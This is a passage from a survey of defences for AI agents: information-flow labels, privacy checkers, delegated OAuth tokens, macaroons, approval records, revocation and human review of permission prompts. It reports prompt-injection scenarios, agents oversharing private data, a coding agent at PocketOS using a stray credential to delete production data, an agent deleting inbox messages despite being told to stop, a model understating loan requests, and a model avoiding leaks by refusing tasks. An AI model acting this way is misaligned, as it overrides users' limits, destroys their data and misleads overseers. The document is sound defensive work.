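- An approved program can produce a cleaned version, for example by removing the comments, and give it a label that includes Cy.
- If A hasn't read the comments yet, it can start a temporary copy of itself to read them. The original keeps its label if it discards the copy, or if a policy allows it to accept a short answer in a fixed form.

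APPA can also refuse a call because an earlier step is missing, in which case the remedy is to complete that step.

The temporary copy starts with all the restrictions of the original, so an agent can't use it to remove a label. Requiring the copy to answer in a fixed form limits how much it can return, but the answer can still be false or harmful. For example, malicious instructions in a letter could cause the copy to choose "low" from a list of permitted severity ratings when the right answer is "high".

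APPA also works out what a tool will read before letting it run. One test uses a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. Checking only the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA adds the ledger's label before checking, and blocks the call if the recipient isn't a permitted reader.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 24 tasks involving common attacks and 20 longer office tasks. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The remedies helped APPA complete many more tasks. On the office tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of runs, compared with 35% without the list of remedies and 56.5% without temporary copies. No attack succeeded with either feature removed.

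The runs repeat the same 44 tasks, so the 1,320 successes are weaker evidence than successes on 1,320 different tasks would be. The paper also reports that FIDES let through about a third of attacks on the office tasks. But the researchers wrote the FIDES policies and left out some of the rules the tasks tested, such as the exact recipient, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of an incomplete policy.

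### Asking a second model whether a message reveals too much

Some disclosures are hard to judge with labels or fixed programs. A cleaned report may contain no names and still describe one customer so closely that Alice recognises the company. A language model can compare the meaning of two texts, which a search for names or account numbers can't do.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a model this way in a system called FLOWSEAL. FLOWSEAL labels records by their origin, such as the sender of an email or the owner of a document. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something outside. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't already trusted, the code sends those records and the proposed message to a separate checking model. That model doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider's persuasive request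 can't reach it directly. It is instructed to block anything that confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a protected record, and it may answer only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

The researchers tried to extract private records from an agent through requests that looked like routine teamwork. They also removed or replaced parts of FLOWSEAL to see what each contributed:

| Version | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
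|---|---|---|
| Written privacy rules only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| FLOWSEAL without interception | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Full FLOWSEAL | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Shim and colleagues found leak rates between 0% and 3.3% across all the attacks they tried. The checking model keeps the system usable, since blocking everything would stop all harmless work. But the system's guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. They prove that no protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the model wrongly outputs "SAFE", and they name paraphrase as its main failure. The model catches many reworded secrets but misses some, particularly when a sensitive value sits inside a longer sentence. It also blocks some harmless messages that only mention a protected record.

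The most relevant result for the sales report is that agents with FLOWSEAL completed only 32.7% of the disclosures that the data's owner was willing to consent to, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with other defences. The FLOWSEAL agents asked for consent less often and apparently gave up on some requests they could have fulfilled. A system tuned to prevent leaks may therefore fail at a job whose purpose is an authorised disclosure. Adding Alice to the list of trusted recipients would let the report through, but FLOWSEAL always permits messages to people on that list, so it would no longer check what else A sent her.

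Other designers give the model less power. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model flag suspicious passages but not authorise a release by itself. Agent libOS similarly lets a classifier veto a message or refer it to someone else, but never approve it. A model that wrongly judges something safe therefore can't override a label. This seems the better choice for customer records, where the model would add a check on a report that Alice is already allowed to receive.

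### Whether a disclosure fits its setting

A list of readers can record that Alice may have a report, but not why she may have it or what she may do with it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data. A patient may properly share it with a doctor but wouldn't expect it to reach a bank's loan officer, even though it is equally sensitive in both cases.

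*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) uses a standard version of the theory that describes each flow of information with five parameters. For the sales report, they could be:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The customers in the records |
| Sender | Agent A, acting for the manager |
| Recipient | Alice |
| Type of information | Sales figures from approved records |
| Transmission principle | For the joint project, after review, and not for passing on |

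Permission to use data for a purpose belongs in the transmission principle, the condition under which information may flow. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), role-based access control cannot express this principle, but attribute-based rules can. The paper's document retrieval system states the principle explicitly and does not use language models to decide whether information may flow. The purpose, like a list of approved recipients, has to come from outside the model.

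Most research has instead tested whether models follow such norms when nothing enforces them, and agents do badly. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks across 11 applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. Every task could be completed without revealing any protected detail. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. Running each task five times raised the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

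In one case, a personnel officer asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent found a background check in the files and included sensitive details from it that the update didn't need. Nobody had planted an instruction or tried to trick the agent.

These rates are higher than a company should expect in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues rewrote the requests to make oversharing more likely, for example by asking for a message that the recipient could understand without other documents. Language models also helped decide which details counted as protected. But the requests never asked for the protected details, and managers do ask for self-contained reports.

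More capable agents don't necessarily leak less data. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer and found a weak correlation (0.49) between completing more tasks and leaking more data. A low leak rate can result from restraint while doing the task or from refusing to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked data in 13.7% of runs and refused only 1.7%, so its leak rate mostly reflects restraint. GPT-5.4 kept its rate down largely by refusing tasks.

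The agents in Guo and colleagues' tests protected obvious identifiers best. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and US social security numbers in 29.4%, but personal preferences in 84.7% and booking details in 76.5%. A filter that searches the sales report for card numbers would therefore catch the data agents already protect best but miss a sentence about which customer is thinking of leaving.

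## Passing authority from user to agent and from agent to agent

Most of the checks described so far depend on knowing who is making a request. When agent A requests customer records from the database, it could be working for the sales manager, who is allowed to read them, or for a trainee, who is not. The database can distinguish these cases only if A's credential shows whom A is working for. A credential is whatever a program presents to prove who it is or what it is allowed to do, such as a password, a key or a token.

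### Whose name is on the request

When an agent logs in with its own service account, the database records its activity under the agent's name, and an administrator can restrict or suspend that account without affecting any employee's. But the login doesn't identify the employee the agent is working for. The account therefore needs enough access for the most senior person the agent serves, and a trainee may get the same records by asking the agent.

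An agent can instead act on a user's behalf. In the crudest version, the manager gives A a password or lets it work in a logged-in session. The database applies the manager's limits but can't apply stricter ones to the agent, and its log records the agent's actions as the manager's. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes this sharing of credentials as a common pattern and raises the same objection to agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account.

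A delegated credential keeps both names.

| Arrangement | What the database can identify | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | Agent A | The user A is working for |
| The manager's own credentials | The manager | That an agent is making the request |
| Delegated credential | The manager and agent A | The task, unless the credential names it |

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the classic failure of the first arrangement in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was acting on two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and had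 no way to specify which one applied to a particular write.

The same thing can happen between agents. Suppose agent A may read customers' payment dispute records and agent B, the reviewer, may not. B finds an odd figure in the draft and asks A for that customer's records. A requests them under its own account, the database allows it because A has permission, and A passes them to B. Neither agent has to be malicious, although a sentence planted in the draft could have prompted B's request.

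One fix is for A to present a credential that identifies B as the requester, so that the database applies B's limits. Hardy preferred to require whoever names a file to also supply the right to use it. B doesn't have that right, so A can't fetch the file for B.

Always limiting A to what both agents may do would block legitimate work. Hardy's compiler needed to write its statistics file, which ordinary users couldn't write to, and A may need the disputes file to tell B whether a total is correct. If A has already read the file for the finance team, it can also copy from its own context without making a request that the database could refuse. Neither repair prevents this, so the data itself has to carry labels.

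### A delegated credential from issue to use

Under OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let one application access another, an authorization server issues tokens and other services accept them. An extension called token exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. The sales report could use it like this:

1. The manager logs in and starts the job. A's software sends the authorization server the manager's token and A's own, and asks for a token to use with the customer database.
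2. The server decides what the new token permits, here only reading the approved records.
3. The server sets an expiry time, such as ten minutes later.
4. When B has to check the figures, the software asks the server for another token, which names B and permits less. Passing on fewer rights than one received is called attenuation.
5. The database checks that the server signed the token, that the token is meant for this database and hasn't expired, and that it covers the requested operation.

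B's token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "sales-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-B",
           "act": { "sub": "agent-A" } },
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "approved-records:read-totals",
  "iat": 1796378400,
  "exp": 1796379000
}
```

Here `sub` is the user, `act` is the current agent, with the previous agent nested inside it, and `aud` is the service that should accept the token. The last two lines give the issue and expiry times in seconds.

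Two 2026 sources disagree about how much of the chain survives. Prakash argues in *AIP* that token exchange produces a new token with no record of the original authorisation. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, points out that nested `act` entries can keep one. The format does allow this, but a server doesn't have to include earlier agents, and RFC 8693 treats them as information only, so the database must base its decision on the current agent. The nested names are more useful to someone investigating afterwards.

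Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An extension called DPoP ties a token to a secret key, which the program must prove it has with each request. Silverlock notes that this proof covers the address and type of the request but not its body. If the body names the recipient of an email, the proof stays valid even if something changes the recipient from Alice to Bob. Silverlock therefore recommends that the software around the model finalize the complete request, check it and then send exactly that version.

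### What the agent protocols require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, builds on OAuth. The July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) require an agent's software to name the server it wants a token for. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other. If a records server needs to call a mail service, it can't forward the token it received. These rules prevent one form of the confused deputy problem, in which a service uses a token that its client obtained for something else.

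Authorization remains optional in MCP, however. Tool servers that connect to the agent locally rather than over the web should take credentials from their environment, often a key stored on the machine. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of the about 2,000 MCP servers it covered. The scan predates the current rules, but a server can still comply with them without requiring a token.

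MCP's scope rules also work against attenuation, because they tend to make a token broader as a run goes on. When a server refuses a request, it should list the scopes that the operation needs. If it lists none at the start, the agent's software asks for every scope the server advertises. If the agent needs more later, the software requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new ones. For example, if one server offers both customer records and email, and A reads the records and then needs to email the report, A ends up with a token for both, although it has finished reading. Keeping the old scopes saves the agent from having to ask for them repeatedly.

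In 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that hand work to each other. Each agent has a card describing it, and according to Prakash the identity on the card is self-declared. A2A supports token exchange. Zhou and Zhang find that MCP and A2A both standardise broad scopes and how the two ends of a connection identify themselves, but don't tie authority to particular operations. A company that uses A2A for the review still has to decide what B's token permits, and the mail service or something in front of it has to check for Alice's address.

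### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

With token exchange, the software has to contact the authorization server at every handoff. Macaroons, a type of token introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. They use HMAC, a function that turns a key and some text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

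Suppose the mail service has a secret key K:

t₀ = HMAC(K, "send mail for the manager")

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "recipient is Alice")

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "before 17:00 on Friday")

Agent A receives t₁ and the first two texts. To give another agent a more restricted token, A adds the deadline, computes t₂ and passes t₂ on with all three texts. The other agent can add further conditions in the same way, but it can't remove the deadline, because that would require t₁. The mail service checks the token it receives by repeating the calculation from K, comparing the result with the value in the token and checking every condition.

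CAPMAS, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, uses tokens of this kind for delegation between agents. Prakash objects that any service able to verify a macaroon must hold K and could therefore forge one. That matters when several companies have to check the same token, but much less when the mail service only checks tokens it issued itself.

Prakash's own protocol, AIP, uses public-key signatures for chains of agents, so a service can verify a token without being able to create one. The user or system that starts the job signs the token's first block, which sets the scopes, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of handoffs. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the next agent's name, the reduced scopes and the purpose. An agent can also add a final block that records the result and the cost. Verification fails if any block widens the scopes.

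In Prakash's tests, each handoff added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a working team of agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or under 0.1% of the total time. It rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which fell into six categories, including attempts to delegate more times than the first block allowed. So speed is no reason to avoid such tokens, and the software seems to enforce its own rules, but the attacks didn't test whether those rules suited the job.

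### The choice of the first scope

Write R₀ for the rights in the first token and Rₙ for the rights after n handoffs. If the keys stay secret and the service checks tokens correctly, the cryptography guarantees that

Rₙ ⊆ … ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀.

A customer's letter, however persuasive, can't make B's token permit more than the token it was derived from. But if R₀ allows email to any address, every agent in the chain may hold a valid token for emailing Bob.

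The guarantee also doesn't cover totals across agents. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent that may buy one item passes this permission to two purchasing agents. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. A limit of one email to Alice would fail the same way, unless emails are counted across all the tokens, either by the mail service or in a shared record.

Some researchers let software choose R₀ from a description of the task. Zhou and Zhang describe a method by El Helou and colleagues that issues tokens with the scopes whose meaning best matches the task. CAPMAS combines such matching with macaroons. Its matching may depend on a model's judgement but its limit on later handoffs doesn't, so the two deserve different levels of trust.

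The scopes a service offers limit even a perfect match. If the mail service's only scope for sending covers every recipient, A could still write to Bob.

### Signing the steps instead of the rights

Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, authorise a sequence of instructions. For the sales report, an employee would approve four steps in advance: retrieve the approved records, draft the report, get B's review, and email the result to Alice. In simplified form, each block contains one instruction and a hash of the next block:

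Bᵢ = (instructionᵢ, H(Bᵢ₊₁))

The employee signs only the head of the chain. If someone changes "Alice" to "Bob" in the last block, that block's hash no longer matches the hash stored in the previous block. Updating the stored hash would change the previous block's own hash, and so on back to the head, whose signature an attacker can't forge.

The system releases one block at a time. A language model reads the instruction and proposes a tool call, and ordinary code checks the call's arguments against the block. If A tries to send the report before the review, the call fails because the system hasn't released the block for sending it.

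Weng and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, on attacks that alter a call's arguments, on instructions adapted to the defence, and on the office tasks in TheAgentCompany. Attack success fell to near zero, and they considered performance on legitimate work acceptable.

This design puts much of what a workflow graph leaves out into one signed object. The employee's approval sets the order of the steps and the limits on each call, and a developer who rewires the graph can't change them without a new signature. The obvious drawback is that someone has to know the steps in advance. Weng and colleagues exclude agents that explore tools freely, and they accept that a conventional workflow engine is enough when the inputs are fully structured and no agent takes part. The sales report falls between these cases and suits the method well, though the signature doesn't protect against a careless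 approval.

### The deletion at PocketOS

At PocketOS, the coding agent found a credential that nobody had given it for the job. The founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which dates the deletion of the production data to 24 April 2026. Abdelwahab gives the hosting company's first-hand account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

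The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When asked afterwards, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, though a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, says Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admits that Railway's set-up process made the broadest choice the easiest. Narrower tokens did exist, but of the options Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth for third-party applications offers "granular permissions". If the domains belonged to the live service,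 a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

The controls described above would have had quite different effects:

| Control | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Written rule against destructive commands | Already in place, and the agent deleted the volume anyway |
| Token for domain operations only | Blocks the deletion |
| Token for one environment | Blocks it only if the production volume is outside that environment |
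| Expiry after a few minutes | Probably blocks it, because the token was stored for other work |
| Proof of a key the agent can't reach | Makes the token in the file useless by itself |
| Check that the token is meant for this service | No effect, because the agent used it at Railway |
| Attenuation at each handoff | No effect, because nobody handed the agent this token |

The last row is easy to overlook. A company can narrow every credential it gives to an agent and still leave a powerful one in a file the agent can open. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. Limiting an agent's authority therefore includes removing old credentials from places it can reach.

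Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping car rental firms reconstruct their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions in its dashboard already were, so a customer can undo one in that time even if the token used was too broad.

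### A new credential for every run

Silverlock's design tries to avoid leftover keys by giving each run of a task its own short-lived authority. Someone first writes a template for a kind of task, such as "monthly sales report". When a run starts, the system calculates the most it may ever do:

ceiling = template ∩ user's rights ∩ agent service's rights ∩ resource owner's policy

A component called the identity broker then issues a credential within that ceiling. The credential identifies the agent, the user and the task, and expires no later than the end of the run. The software around the model holds the key that proves ownership of the credential, so the model never has it. A gets access to the approved records if the manager starts the sales report, but gets less access if the trainee starts it from the same template. The agent can't raise the ceiling during the run, even through MCP's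 procedure for requesting more scopes.

The ceiling can shrink during a task. In Silverlock's example, an agent reconciles accounts every night by comparing a payment processor's report with two ledgers, then posts a summary to a finance channel. It is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the system withdraws access to the processor and its support desk before showing the report to the model. An attacker has planted an instruction in a ledger to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent can't follow it because it can no longer reach the support desk, even though the original ceiling allowed that access.

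The summary in this example has a status and some totals, but no free text. The sales report would be harder to protect because it is prose and its reader is outside the company. The system could block every outside route except one email to Alice, but the credential wouldn't control how much A revealed in that email.

To keep the templates accurate, Silverlock proposes reviewing them against records of past runs. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If the same request is repeatedly refused in runs that fail, it may suggest adding the permission. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion, and any change applies only to later runs. This caution is sensible because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

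Silverlock presents an architecture and a worked example but no measurements. The design assumes each run has one source of authority, fixed at the start. If two colleagues share an agent and only one may see revenue figures, the agent can leak those figures when it answers the other. Limiting the agent to what both may see makes it less useful, and giving each colleague a separate run loses the shared context. According to Silverlock, a complete solution for shared agents is probably not yet possible.

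### Standards in late 2026

Official work is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

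The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to co-author Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". In mid-November, the page offered a summary of the comments and a resource hub. The centre was still inviting comments and had not yet drafted a project description, so its planned practice guide is probably some way off.

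NIST notes that companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that only one service will accept. As a starting point, it recommends OAuth for authorisation and SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions than ordinary scopes, so a token could specify Alice as the only recipient, provided that the mail service supports and checks that detail.

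Transaction Tokens, another proposal, carry information about the original request through a chain of services. NIST describes them as a way to help ensure that authority narrows as it is passed along. But Prakash reads the draft version for agents as having no rules for narrowing, and notes that it works only within one trust domain, such as a single company's systems. For now, a company that wants B to have fewer rights than A has to arrange that another way.

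Delegation between organisations is even less settled. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, written by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, notes that systems often pass on only some of the conditions attached to a delegation. The partner company's software might receive the sales report and the right to open it, but not the manager's condition that only Alice may read it. The document is a pre-draft, and its abstract has not yet been written.

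## Approvals, expiry and withdrawal of permission

A valid token can establish that agent A may send email for the manager, but not that agent B has approved this particular email or that the manager still wants Alice to have the report. Either can change in the minutes between an approval and the action it allows.

### Tying an approval to one action

If the orchestration system records only that B has approved the report, A can add another customer's figures afterwards and send Alice a draft that B never read. The Cedar rule for the sending step prevents this with a hash of the approved file, but the hash covers only the file. A could attach the approved report and add a cover note about a customer who is behind on payments, and the check would pass. The approval therefore has to cover the whole email:

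```json
{
  "approver": "agent-B",
  "action": "send_email",
  "to": ["alice@partner.example"],
  "message_hash": "9f2c...",
  "grant_version": 4,
  "expires": "Friday 17:00",
  "uses": 1
}
```

The grant version links B's approval to the manager's grant. If the manager changes the grant, the version number changes too, and the old approval stops working. The system would use this record as follows:

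1. A's model proposes an email. The software around the model fixes the complete message and saves it as a statement of what A intends to do.
2. B reads the saved message, and the system stores B's approval with the message's hash.
3. Just before sending, a policy check recalculates the hash and compares the recipients. It also confirms that the approval is unused and in date, and that the grant version is current.
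4. The mail service returns an identifier for the sent message. The system keeps it as a receipt and marks the approval as used.

Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian separate from the agent holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description.

The second step fails if B reads A's description of the email instead of the email. *Janus* (2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that approves loans. Its system ties each approval to the proposal the approver was asked about, and writes the evidence to a signed log before the action takes effect. When the model approved six loans above its limit, the system refused all six. But the system doesn't check whether the model's declaration matches the original request. In tests where every request got approval, the system paid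 four loans in one version and three in another because the declarations understated the requests.

An expiry time limits how long an old approval can do harm, but doesn't detect changes before then. If Alice leaves the partner company an hour after B's approval, the message and the hash stay the same, so the check before sending has to look her up in the directory again.

### Three failures at a financial platform

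*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) describes SAGE-Fin, a control layer for financial agents that repeats such checks when a component uses an authorisation. Each authorisation specifies the exact text or order, the customer, the scope, the policy version, an expiry time and the conditions that must still hold at that point. Authorisations of different types aren't interchangeable, so reserving money for a trade doesn't permit the trade. The paper calls these authorisations "receipts", although the system issues them before the action.

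The paper reports three failures in the customer service workflow that a digital-asset platform used before SAGE-Fin:

- A customer asked how to reset identity verification and received a correct answer from the platform's written procedure. After a conversation about account recovery, the customer asked again, and the agent gave practically the same answer.
- The agent quoted a fee for a particular account from the general price schedule. The customer was on a different tier, and the record of that tier was missing or out of date.
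- A customer in a restricted jurisdiction repeated a question after the workflow had reached its final stage. The workflow moved on without the information it needed about where to escalate the case.

Tang and colleagues attribute the first failure to reused authority, the second to stale evidence and the third to missing information. The fee quote is the clearest example. The repeated answer looks more like poor service than an action without permission, because it was correct both times.

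A second analyst confirmed that the old workflow had caught none of the three cases. These are the only cases the institution cleared for publication, and Tang and colleagues say the cases don't give a general failure rate. The account of how SAGE-Fin would have handled each case was also reconstructed afterwards.

SAGE-Fin's check on customer responses has since handled real requests at the platform. A team separate from the developers reviewed it favourably, but the paper gives no figures from that review. The checks on trades and policy changes are still prototypes.

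In a set of 616 invented cases, a version of the prototype that checked authority only at the time of issue approved 61 that the full version rejected. The researchers wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so the result confirms that the second check works as designed but doesn't show how often a company would need it. The prototype also keeps no record of used authorisations. In a system with the same gap, agent A could send Alice the same approved report twice.

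### Work that continues after permission ends

The delayed effects that Zhou and Zhang describe call for different checks:

| Situation | What to recheck | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The manager withdraws approval while the email waits in a queue | The approval and the current grant version | At the component that releases messages from the queue |
| A loses access to the customer records but still has a copy | Whether A may still use the copy, and who may receive it | Before each step that uses the copy, and again before disclosure |
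| The mail service times out, and A doesn't know whether it sent the email | The outcome of the first attempt | At the mail service, using the first attempt's identifier |
| A abandons the draft while B is still reviewing it | Whether the task that B received is still current | At B's next tool call, and when A receives B's result |

Once the mail service has accepted the queued email, the company's options depend on the service. Zhou and Zhang point out that some services can cancel a request, others can recognise duplicates or report an outcome, and many offer only some of these features. A developer should check what the service supports before relying on withdrawal as a safeguard.

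Whether A can still use the copied records depends on why it lost access. If the manager has only moved A to another project, the finished report may still be fine to send. If a customer has withdrawn consent, A probably shouldn't use the copy at all. An expired database token doesn't indicate which case applies, so whoever removes the access has to record what should happen to existing copies.

Because the manager allowed only one email, the system should treat it as sent after the timeout until the mail service confirms that the first attempt failed. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of a shared limit before each operation, with the check and the reservation in one indivisible step so that two agents can't both claim the last email. The reservation stays in place while the outcome is unknown. If the service never replies, the reservation blocks the report indefinitely, so someone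 needs the authority to decide whether to risk a duplicate. Any retry should send the saved message under its original identifier, without using the model to write it again.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a further difficulty with sub-agents. Auto mode lets a classifier approve or block a coding agent's actions in place of the user. When the main agent delegates work, its instruction appears to the sub-agent's classifier as the user's message, so any task looks fully authorised. Anthropic runs one check at the handoff, which can refuse the delegation, and another when the result comes back, which can only attach a warning. Neither check would alert B if A changed its plan in the middle of B's review. The system could catch such a change by giving every task a version number and checking at each of B's tool calls that the number is still current.

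### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Removing a permission doesn't always remove the access it granted. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access control system in which two permissions can overlap, so a user who deletes one may leave the other in force. The user is responsible for noticing the remaining permission.

Agents can also receive the same permission from several sources, so an agent may be right to keep its access after one source withdraws permission. Suppose agent A and the finance team's agent, F, both let agent B read sales totals, and B passes this permission to a helper, H. If A withdraws its permission, B still has permission from F, so H's continued access may also be correct.

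Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for such cases. They represent agents as points in a graph G and delegations as arrows, starting from trusted roots. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. If reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path, withdrawing delegation e should end the authority of

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

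that is, the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. In the example, T(e) is empty, so B and H both continue.

Simpler methods withdraw either too much permission or too little. A system that cuts off everyone below the withdrawn delegation would stop B and H unnecessarily. A system that checks only its own company's agents would let an agent at the partner company keep permission it should have lost, if B had passed its permission to that agent and A had been B's only source.

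When several delegations are withdrawn at once, their effect has to be calculated together. If only A or only F withdraws, no agent loses permission, but if both withdraw, B should lose its permission. A program that handles the two withdrawals separately and combines the results would therefore leave B active. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have lost permission in about 21% of cases.

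Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of LangGraph workflows and inputs, and 13 of them contained an agent with more than one source of authority. They examined 320 withdrawals in which the agent had another source. In every case, VERA kept the agent active and the method that cuts off everyone below stopped it. Both results follow directly from the definitions. The count of 13 out of 25 is more informative, but the workflows were chosen for the study and may not be typical.

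VERA's rule applies only when any one source of authority is enough. Sending the sales report requires both the manager's grant and B's approval, so withdrawing either should stop it. The delegations must also cover the same permission, so F's permission to check disputes shouldn't let B keep working on a sales report that A has cancelled.

VERA determines who should lose authority but doesn't deliver the news. Until a service learns of a withdrawal, it may keep accepting the agent's calls. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for this with

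v · (TTL + δ),

where v is the agent's rate of calls, TTL is how long its authority lasts without renewal, and δ is the delay in spreading the news. An agent that makes two calls a second, with a 60-second lifetime and a 5-second delay, could make 130 calls after the withdrawal.

### How well people review requests

A person can apply knowledge that no rule contains. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the loan system of the same name) gives the example of someone who emails an agent asking for details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. Similarly, the manager might know that a competitor is about to buy Alice's company, which no check on her address would reveal.

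Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

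Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions. Some of the plan rejections must have been about the plan's quality rather than permission, but a manager who reads "send all customer records to an outside analysis service" in a plan can still stop it.

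An agent may ask for approval only after the harm has happened. If the system asks the manager only about the final email, A may already have disclosed the records to a hosted model, and refusing the email won't reverse that. An agent may also act without asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

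Replacing the person with a classifier avoids fatigue but brings back the problem of stretched approvals. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier instruction as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

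### Asking less often

People can also make some decisions in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject every action, and another reviewed only the requests that a model passed on. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

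| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s, including writing the rules |

The rules reduced requests but also blocked fewer unrequested actions. Of the gaps from the two groups, only the gap from the first remained significant after statistical correction. The time savings were also too small to be reliable.

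The participants' choice of rules explains much of this. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They also often went against their own stated preferences. Before the test, they had said that the assistant should never take certain actions, but they approved 24 of the 56 requests to take them.

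Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since users can legitimately extend an assistant's permissions by approving an action. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. The study also involved no real money or data. Still, an "ask" rule protects users only to the extent that they refuse actions they should not allow.

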